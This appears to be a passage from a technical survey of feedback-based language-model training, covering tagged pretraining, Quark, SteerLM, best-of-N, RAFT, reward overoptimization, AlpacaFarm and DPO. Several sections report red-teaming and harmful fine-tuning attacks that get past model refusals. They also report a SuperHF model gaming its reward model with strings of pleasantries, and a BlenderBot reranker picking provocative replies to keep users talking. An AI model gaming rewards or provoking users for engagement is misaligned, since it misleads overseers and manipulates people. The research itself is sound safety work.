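$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}} = -\alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{(R_i - V_{ij})/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid \cdot) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} (V_{ij} - R_i)^2$$

The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with tags. Toxicity was still falling when training ended, for both conditional training and filtering. As in the CRINGE experiments, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the generated texts.

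Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, and on code style it beat conditional training. RWR and AWR barely improved on standard training. The weighting formula may explain RWR's result on toxicity. Scores ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the weights ran from 0.37 to 1, and the most toxic sentence possible still counted more than a third as much as a harmless one.

### What each method cost

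To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues used samples from GPT-3 to compute the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each small model. A low value means that the small model assigns high probability to GPT-3's text. By this measure, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on personal data and code, while conditional training offered one of the best available trade-offs on all three tasks. However, the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, and the code results show that it can mislead. On programming problems, only filtering matched standard training given 100 attempts per problem, and conditional training did no better than RWR or AWR.

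The researchers also took the two sets of models that had been trained on general text and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. For comparison, an untrained network of the same size averaged 53.4 on these tests.

| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
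| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The poor RWR and AWR scores in the toxicity column may be mostly due to batch size rather than the losses. On that task, both methods used batches 16 times as large as the others did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. On the personal data task, where batch sizes were equal, the gap nearly disappears.

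### Attacks on the tagged models

For red-teaming, InstructGPT generated prompts likely to draw out bad text over ten rounds, with the most effective prompts from each round serving as examples for the next. On average, the conditional models produced much smaller amounts of toxic text and personal data than the standard ones, by up to a factor of ten. But every model kept getting worse with each round, with no sign of levelling off.

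Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data, where it did worse than standard training. The strongest prompt against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. The unlikelihood model was also very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, so some of its safety may have come from damage to its language ability.

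Tags look less effective against the strongest single prompts than they do on average. For personal data, the worst prompt found for the conditional model was a list of invented email addresses, which produced 0.058 detected items per character. The worst prompt found for the standard model produced 0.036. A good tag makes email addresses less likely in general, but apparently not when the prompt is made up almost entirely of them.

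### Tags from the start or later

Korbak and colleagues next tested whether developers could pretrain normally and add the feedback afterwards. They fine-tuned standard models with feedback, either for 1.66 billion tokens after 1.66 billion tokens of pretraining, or for 300 million after 2.97 billion. Tagging from the start gave better scores on all three tasks. On personal data, the conditional model produced 1.3 detected items per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 after the longer fine-tuning and 2.3 after the shorter. On the same task, attackers needed ten rounds to bring the conditional model to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

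The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the conditional model had seen two to eleven times as much labelled text. Fine-tuning with tags was also at a disadvantage because adding the two new tokens to a trained model made it worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run. But even that run, at 300 million tokens, was about a tenth of all the training, a much larger share than developers usually give to fine-tuning.

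In a footnote, the researchers say they tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out of these results because they could not get it to compete with supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that tags beat other simple losses on small models that continue text, but not that they beat a well-tuned RLHF system or work in conversation.

### Tags in fine-tuning

Other researchers had already tried tags on pretrained models. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, use several tags, so that the model can aim for the best text and not just acceptable text. Their method repeats three steps:

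1. Sample text from the current model, starting from the best tag, and score it.
2. Sort all the samples collected so far by score, divide them into K equal groups, and give each group its own tag r_k.
3. Train on every group with the likelihood loss, plus a KL penalty that keeps the model near the original.

For a sample y from group k, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) + \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

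Lu and colleagues tested this on the large version of GPT-2 with five groups, using Perspective's toxicity score as the reward. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The last column gives a rough measure of fluency, the perplexity of the output on the web prompts as computed by a larger GPT-2.

| | Web prompts | Story prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
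| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

Quark, which doesn't use a value function, did slightly better than PPO. Human judges saw less difference between the two. On the web prompts they found each method's text less toxic than the other's 12% of the time, though on story prompts they favoured Quark by 15% to 8%.

In further toxicity tests, training only on the best group reduced the toxic rate from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. The worse samples therefore helped to preserve fluency and variety. Training on the best group without any tags left the rate at 14.6%. When the frozen original model supplied all the samples, the rate was 18.3%, so the method works largely because the model trains on new text it generates itself.

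On repetition, unlikelihood training worked better than Quark. Judges gave unlikelihood an overall score of 3.00, Quark 2.77 and the combination 3.87.

Quark's tests all involved continuing a passage. AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated judges, later compared this kind of reward conditioning with RLHF on chat instructions. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) used labels for dialogue and summaries. Each training text contains a question, then the word "Bad" and the losing reply from a preference pair, then the word "Good" and the winning reply. The model therefore sees the bad reply while it learns to write the good one. Because the two replies are often similar, the model can learn to copy, so training hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

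The researchers fine-tuned models including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and had 75 people compare the results. The dialogue figures are averages of the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

| Opponent | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Opponent preferred | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 49.5% | 15.2% | 35.3% |
| SFT on good replies | 39.4% | 19.1% | 41.5% |
| SFT with single tags | 36.8% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
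| SFT with unlikelihood | 56.0% | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| RLHF with PPO | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.8% |

Single tags and RLHF lost by nearly the same margin, which suggests they were about equally good here. Unlikelihood training seems to have made the model worse than it was without fine-tuning. The judges rated new replies placed into old conversations, and nobody talked to the models. The RLHF baseline may also not represent the method well, although Liu and colleagues did tune its settings.

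On summaries, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT with the smallest models but overtook both SFT and RLHF as the models grew. A small model probably gains little from an example of a bad reply in its context.

### Ratings in place of tags

SteerLM, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets users specify the qualities they want in a reply. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A 13-billion-parameter model first learns to predict people's ratings of a reply on nine attributes. It then rates the replies in a public set of conversations, and the larger model learns to write each reply given the prompt and the ratings. Users can then request, for example, a very helpful but brief reply.

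However, *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't enforce the ratings requested in the prompt. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by sampling several replies to each prompt and using the rating model and Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reply should be given the requested ratings. It then trains the policy towards those probabilities with a KL loss. This brings back two parts of RLHF, a scorer and replies from the model itself.

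Models trained on labelled text can also drift too far from the SFT model. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM did this and had a very large perplexity, while DPO stayed close. NVIDIA's later dataset paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports training a 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. This raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0.

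### Larger pretraining runs

None of the larger pretraining studies repeats the full 2023 comparison, but Google has used the method in its own models. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging only part of the pretraining text worked well against toxicity in PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023. The *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) lists "data filtering and conditional pre-training" among the company's safety measures, along with SFT and reinforcement learning. The report does not separate the effects of these measures, so Gemini shows that tagging is practical at scale but not how much it helps.

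Maini and colleagues tested this more directly with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scattered a warning tag through harmful pages, at 5% of positions. When the model generates a reply, a search procedure extends several candidates at once and discards the half that the tag is most likely to follow. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% for a model that was trained with the tag only during fine-tuning.

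This agrees with the 2023 finding that early labels work better than late ones. But the 8% appears to be the rate for the complete system, and its synthetic text had already reduced the rate to 20% without tags, so the tags and the search explain only part of the gap. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also supports starting early. With ordinary decoding, models were safer when safety data was introduced at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

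*Steerable by Design* (2026) extends conditional pretraining to a 3-billion-parameter chat model to steer its replies towards chosen concepts. It compares this model with models given SteerLM-style fine-tuning on 361,018 conversations. The fine-tuned models start from Pythia-2.8B, which was pretrained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding the labels during pretraining.

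### Judgements after the text

A tag before a sentence guides what the model writes. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the label after the text, as a judgement of it. Its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier adds a note after each passage that reads either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and to stop if it finds a problem.

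Li and colleagues argue that removing bad text is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this with a 135-million-parameter model in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but classed naming a drug that would cause heart failure as harmful.

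Filtering out the harmful statements did not stop the model from reversing the safe ones. Harmful requests succeeded 30.6% of the time when attackers wrote the first words of the reply, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. When the text was labelled with judgements instead, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75%.

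The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. All of them refused direct harmful requests almost every time. Attackers then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. After that, more than 75% of harmful requests succeeded against both the standard model and the one from Maini and colleagues, compared with 7% against the model with judgements. The model from Maini and colleagues had different training data, so a fairer comparison is with a model that learned to write judgements only after pretraining. That model recognised 80% of unsafe replies. The model trained to write judgements throughout recognised 91%, but raised a few more false alarms. It was also more likely to keep judging its own replies after harmful fine-tuning.

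The 7% attack success rate holds only when the developer controls the model. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and made the model begin every reply with a judgement. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and from zero to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning. The method would therefore do little to protect a model whose parameters anyone can download.

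The advantage against prompt-based attacks held at all four model sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the models that learned to judge text only after pretraining improved quickly with size, and came closer to matching the others at recognising unsafe text. Li and colleagues suggest that adding judgements to only the last part of the pretraining text may be enough for larger models.

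## Fine-tuning on selected replies

Filtering and tagging start from large amounts of existing text, while other methods apply ordinary SFT to a much smaller set of carefully chosen replies. These may be human-written replies, the preferred replies from preference pairs, or the best of the model's own outputs.

### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of careful selection in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

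Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard, and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT graded replies from 1 to 6. Removing the quality filter from the 2,000 Stack Exchange training examples lowered the grade by half a point. Replacing the filtered examples with wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, also lowered it. Using up to 16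 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in ten live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. So a few examples can bring out a skill, but the first 1,000 had not brought out skill in conversation. With only 13 safety examples in training, LIMA also gave unsafe replies to 20% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 4 of the 10 with malicious intent.

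The comparison with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI's model had a different base and different data. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept the base model fixed. Crowdworkers preferred LLaMA 7B to text-davinci-003 44.3% of the time when it was fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction examples, and 40.7% of the time when it was fine-tuned on 52,000. More examples again brought no gain, but training the 10,000-example model on preference data with PPO raised its figure to 55.1%.

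### The preferred reply of each pair

The simplest way to use preference pairs is to drop the losing replies and fine-tune on the winners. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) did this in *RAFT* with LLaMA 7B and 112,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's average score from their reward model rose from −0.44 to 0.77, still well below the 1.87 average of the winning replies it was trained on.

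Selecting replies helps less when both come from the model being trained. The winner is only the better of two ordinary samples, and if both are bad, the model imitates a bad reply. Dubois and colleagues tried this method, which they called Binary FeedME, with 10,000 pairs. When they used human preferences, the win rate fell from 44.3% to 37.9%.

The name comes from FeedME, the supervised method OpenAI used to train text-davinci-002 on model samples that labellers gave their top rating. With such a rating, labellers can reject both replies to a prompt, so the failure of the binary version is only weak evidence against OpenAI's method.

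### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can choose among far more than two samples. Suppose a model's reply to a prompt is bad with probability 30%, passable with probability 60% and good with probability 10%. If the reward model ranks the replies correctly, best-of-N returns a bad reply only when all N samples are bad, which has probability 0.3^N. It returns a good one with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

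| N | Bad | Passable | Good | KL from the original model | Upper bound on KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.30 | 3.86 |

The bound in the last column depends only on N. Let u be the share of the model's replies that score below a given reply. If the model has a great many possible replies, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random sample, and has density Nu^(N−1) for the best of N. The KL divergence is then

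$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16 the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84, and for N = 128 it gives 4.852 − 0.992 = 3.86. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when each possible reply is improbable, so that the N samples all differ. In the example, the good reply starts with a probability of 10%, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10 = 2.30, however large N is.

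Best-of-N sampling produces a higher-scoring reply than a single sample from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, when the reward model that selects the reply also scores the comparison. This is because N + 1 independent samples are all equally likely to be the best. The limit is 94% for N = 16 and 99% for N = 128.

The gains slow because a new sample helps only if it scores higher than the best one so far. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 samples lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Each step takes ten times as many samples as the last and adds less. More generally, Dong and colleagues show that if rewards span a range B, the average gain from choosing the best of N samples is at most B√(½ log N).

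In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. They taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, first by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. People preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by a reward model, to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with PPO on the same reward model to the imitation model's answers only 58% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-64 brought little further benefit.

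Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per answer, and it can visit many websites before the reward model judges what it found. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-N models, so it was probably more accurate on these than on PPO's. PPO needs careful tuning, and it makes answers less varied, which gives best-of-N less to choose from when the two are combined. Tuning the baseline imitation model also closed much of the initial gap between it and PPO.

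### Training on the best samples

Best-of-N makes every reply about N times as expensive. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves that cost into training. RAFT repeats four steps:

1. Sample K replies to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score them with the reward model.
3. Keep the best reply to each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replies, then start again with new prompts.

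RAFT samples, scores and trains in separate steps, so it needs only one network in memory at a time, whereas PPO normally needs four. Dong and colleagues ran it on their supervised fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model with 2,048 prompts per round. With 32 replies sampled per prompt, the model's average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. On 100 test prompts, people preferred RAFT's reply 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 to 32 against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty and a higher reward.

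This comparison favours RAFT because RAFT updated the whole model, while the researchers had to train PPO with LoRA because of memory limits. LoRA adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Despite updating more parameters, RAFT was faster, taking about 7 hours compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run.

As expected, raising K had diminishing returns. At a slightly lower sampling temperature, the final reward was 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for K = 16 and 2.33 for K = 32. The trained model also scored lower than best-of-N sampling at run time. The original SFT model had an average reward of 3.43 with 32 attempts per prompt, while the RAFT model reached 2.29 with one attempt after ten or more rounds.

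Meta has used the technique to train its chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N samples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and using a reward model to select one for the supervised fine-tuning data.

Rejection sampling can also extend what a model has learned through reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, its developers had the model attempt each question four times and filtered the attempts for correct answers and other qualities, which left about a million examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and gave it a second stage of reinforcement learning. They call reinforcement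 learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning, and used the selected samples to extend the model's reasoning to more questions.

### Errors in the reward model

Selection favours replies that the reward model overrates. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the amount by which a selected reply's score exceeds the mean is then error. Selecting from more candidates still improves true quality in this simple case, but only half as fast as it raises the score. With real reward models, true quality eventually falls as the number of candidates grows.

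Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then selected replies with the small models and scored them with the large one. For best-of-N, the true reward followed

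$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. PPO showed the same rise and fall. It moved the model much further from the original for the same improvement, although its best true reward was slightly higher than best-of-N's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. The law fits closely when a 70-billion-parameter model replaces the human and the reward models have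 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on the selected replies passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. *SuperHF* (Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford) repeatedly trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring reply in a batch. The model's reward rose steadily, but it began to end its answers with strings of pleasantries such as "Have a great day too :)". When asked what would make a friend's fridge stink, it gave an answer that, pleasantries included, scored 0.53, while refusals by ChatGPT and by one of the researchers scored 0.36.

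The model's scores on separate tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all fell, with harmlessness dropping from 0.638 to 0.534. The project's PPO baseline failed to learn, so its results can't be used to compare the methods. A later paper, also called *SuperHF* (2023), adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss. It reports less gaming of the reward model and results at least as good as RLHF's when GPT-4 judges the replies.

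A selected dataset can also change behaviour that nobody meant to train. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers took models with deliberately implanted faults and fine-tuned them on their own replies, as selected by a public reward model. Some models became less misaligned and others more so. The researchers recommend auditing the procedure for changes in alignment instead of treating it as a neutral way to improve a model.

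### What the discarded samples could teach

With K = 32, the loop discards 31 of every 32 replies. SFT on the remaining one lowers the probability of the others, but without regard to their quality. In the example with three replies, if each reply is treated as a single choice with its own logit, one training step on the good reply lowers the logit of the passable reply by 0.6 and that of the bad reply by 0.3, because the passable one was more probable. The bad reply becomes less common overall but more common relative to the passable one. Selection corrects this over many rounds because the bad reply is almost never selected, but a loss that used its low score would need fewer samples.

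*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on all the samples and weights each by its reward. Simply multiplying the likelihood loss by a negative reward gives a loss with no lower bound, as minimising log p does, and training collapsed. A stabilised version consistently outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics benchmarks, where answers are easier to check than in open conversation.

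In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to match the whole distribution that best-of-N produces. They show that this distribution is the optimal RLHF policy for a reward of approximately log u, where u is the fraction of the model's samples that a reply beats, with a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1). A reply better than 1% of the samples gets −4.6, a median reply gets −0.69 and the best possible reply gets 0. Best-of-N therefore puts more weight on avoiding bad replies than on finding outstanding ones. The reward depends only on how the replies rank, not on the reward model's scale.

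BOND minimises a mixture of two KL divergences:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

Minimising the first term amounts to SFT on best-of-N samples. The second term scores replies from the current policy and lowers the probability of those that rank low, so it uses the information that SFT discards. In an experiment on news summaries with N = 8, weighting the two terms equally raised the summaries' rank significantly more than using the first term alone.

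Matching best-of-N for a large N would take many samples, so Sessa and colleagues work up to it in stages. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 model is equivalent to best-of-4, and M such stages give best-of-2^M. Their practical version draws one reply from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy of it. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the copy's two replies and penalises the policy's own reply by log 16 if it scores below both of them. A median reply scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (log 16)/4 = log 2 = 0.69, as the theory requires.

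On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO) at each of four penalty strengths. Google also used BOND for the Gemma 1.1 chat models. However, BOND needs a reward model, fresh samples and a policy-gradient step, and its developers describe it as a form of RLHF.

### AlpacaFarm

Most of the experiments so far compare one or two methods on their own data. AlpacaFarm compares several methods that all start from LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and use the same 10,000 preference pairs. To reduce costs, Dubois and colleagues simulated the annotators with 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, while another human agreed 66% of the time. For the training data, the researchers also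 flipped a quarter of the simulated choices to imitate human inconsistency.

The finished models answered 805 instructions, and the simulated annotators compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003. The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with crowdworkers supplying both the training preferences and the final judgements. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, with standard errors of up to 1.8 points. Expert iteration here means fine-tuning on best-of-N samples.

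| Method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

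SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the pretrained model. PPO improves on SFT by about 10 points with either kind of feedback. Expert iteration keeps only part of the gain from best-of-N, and with human feedback its lead over SFT is within the margin of error. Expert iteration here appears to sample and train only once, while RAFT repeats the process many times, which may be why RAFT did better against PPO.

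Quark did worse in AlpacaFarm than in its toxicity tests, but AlpacaFarm did not test the full method. Dubois and colleagues used a variant that trains only on the best-scoring group of samples, and Lu and colleagues had found that training this way harms fluency. Reward conditioning, which puts a good or bad tag before each reply, did worse than plain SFT. The tags probably carried little information, because the two replies in a pair came from the same model and many labels were wrong.

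Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model may be important, since Binary FeedME and reward conditioning, which do not use one, failed to improve on SFT. DPO does not fit this explanation, because it matched PPO in the simulation without a separate reward model. Researchers later used AlpacaFarm to test Pairwise CRINGE.

The benchmark's results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. With human or noisy simulated preferences, win rates rose and then fell as the researchers optimised harder against the reward model. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human preferences. Even so, PPO produced a better model when trained on the single-prompt preferences, with a win rate of 50% among crowdworkers, compared with 43% when trained on the noisy ones.

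Some of the improvement may be due to length, since both crowdworkers and simulated judges preferred longer replies. The average reply grew from 278 characters after SFT to 570 with best-of-16, and PPO also produced much longer replies than SFT. The instructions were simple single requests, so the results may not carry over to long conversations.

### Choosing replies by users' reactions

A scorer can learn from what users do next instead of from annotators. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent during its public deployment. The classifiers predicted the user's reaction to a reply, such as whether the user would answer at length or with joy. A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the best predicted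 reaction. Like the reranking in the FITS experiments, this method left the dialogue model's parameters unchanged.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the ordinary model's replies. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' over 90% of the time.

| Reaction the system aimed for | Wins minus losses, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
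| None (ordinary model) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Not negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies that got any answer rewards those that keep the conversation going, and it led the chatbot to give more controversial and confrontational replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that these provoke people into responding again. Meta's later experiment with hearts had the opposite side effect, and the model ended conversations early.

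In overall preference, crowdworkers gave the biggest lead to the system that aimed for answers of at least 20 words, although it was unfriendly more often than the ordinary model. Selecting for joy gave nearly as large a lead and halved the share of controversial replies. All the reaction signals also made the chatbot ask for information more often, in 41% to 60% of replies compared with 32.5% for the ordinary model. Simply choosing the most probable of the 20 candidates raised this share to 43%, so part of the increase comes from reranking.

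## Direct preference optimization

DPO matched PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation, although DPO trains no separate reward model and generates no replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from a formula that gives the optimal policy under RLHF's objective for any reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, so the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself.

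### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose that the reward r is known. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises J(π), the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Since that divergence is itself an average over the policy's replies, both terms fit inside one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

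The denominator multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't sum to one, so they are not probabilities yet. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of π*, the objective is

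$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

The table works this out for a prompt with three possible replies.

| Reply | Reference model | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
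| A | 50% | 0 | 18% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 29% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 53% | 80% |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and Z is 2.79. Halving β gives the reward more weight, so C gets most of the probability.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible reply. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of 20 tokens. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach π* by trial and error.

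### From the reward to a loss

Taking logs of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-reply example with β = 1, reply C has a log-ratio of log(0.53/0.20) = 0.97, and log Z is 1.03. They add up to 2, C's original reward.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. With h* for the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref), this leaves

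$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h^*(x,y_1) - h^*(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

The quantity that nobody could compute has gone. What remains is a prediction of people's choices from two policies. DPO puts the policy it is training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

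Here h_θ = log(π_θ/π_ref) is the log-ratio for the policy in training. The loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with βh_θ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call βh_θ the implicit reward. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two replies, where Z cancels for the same reason.

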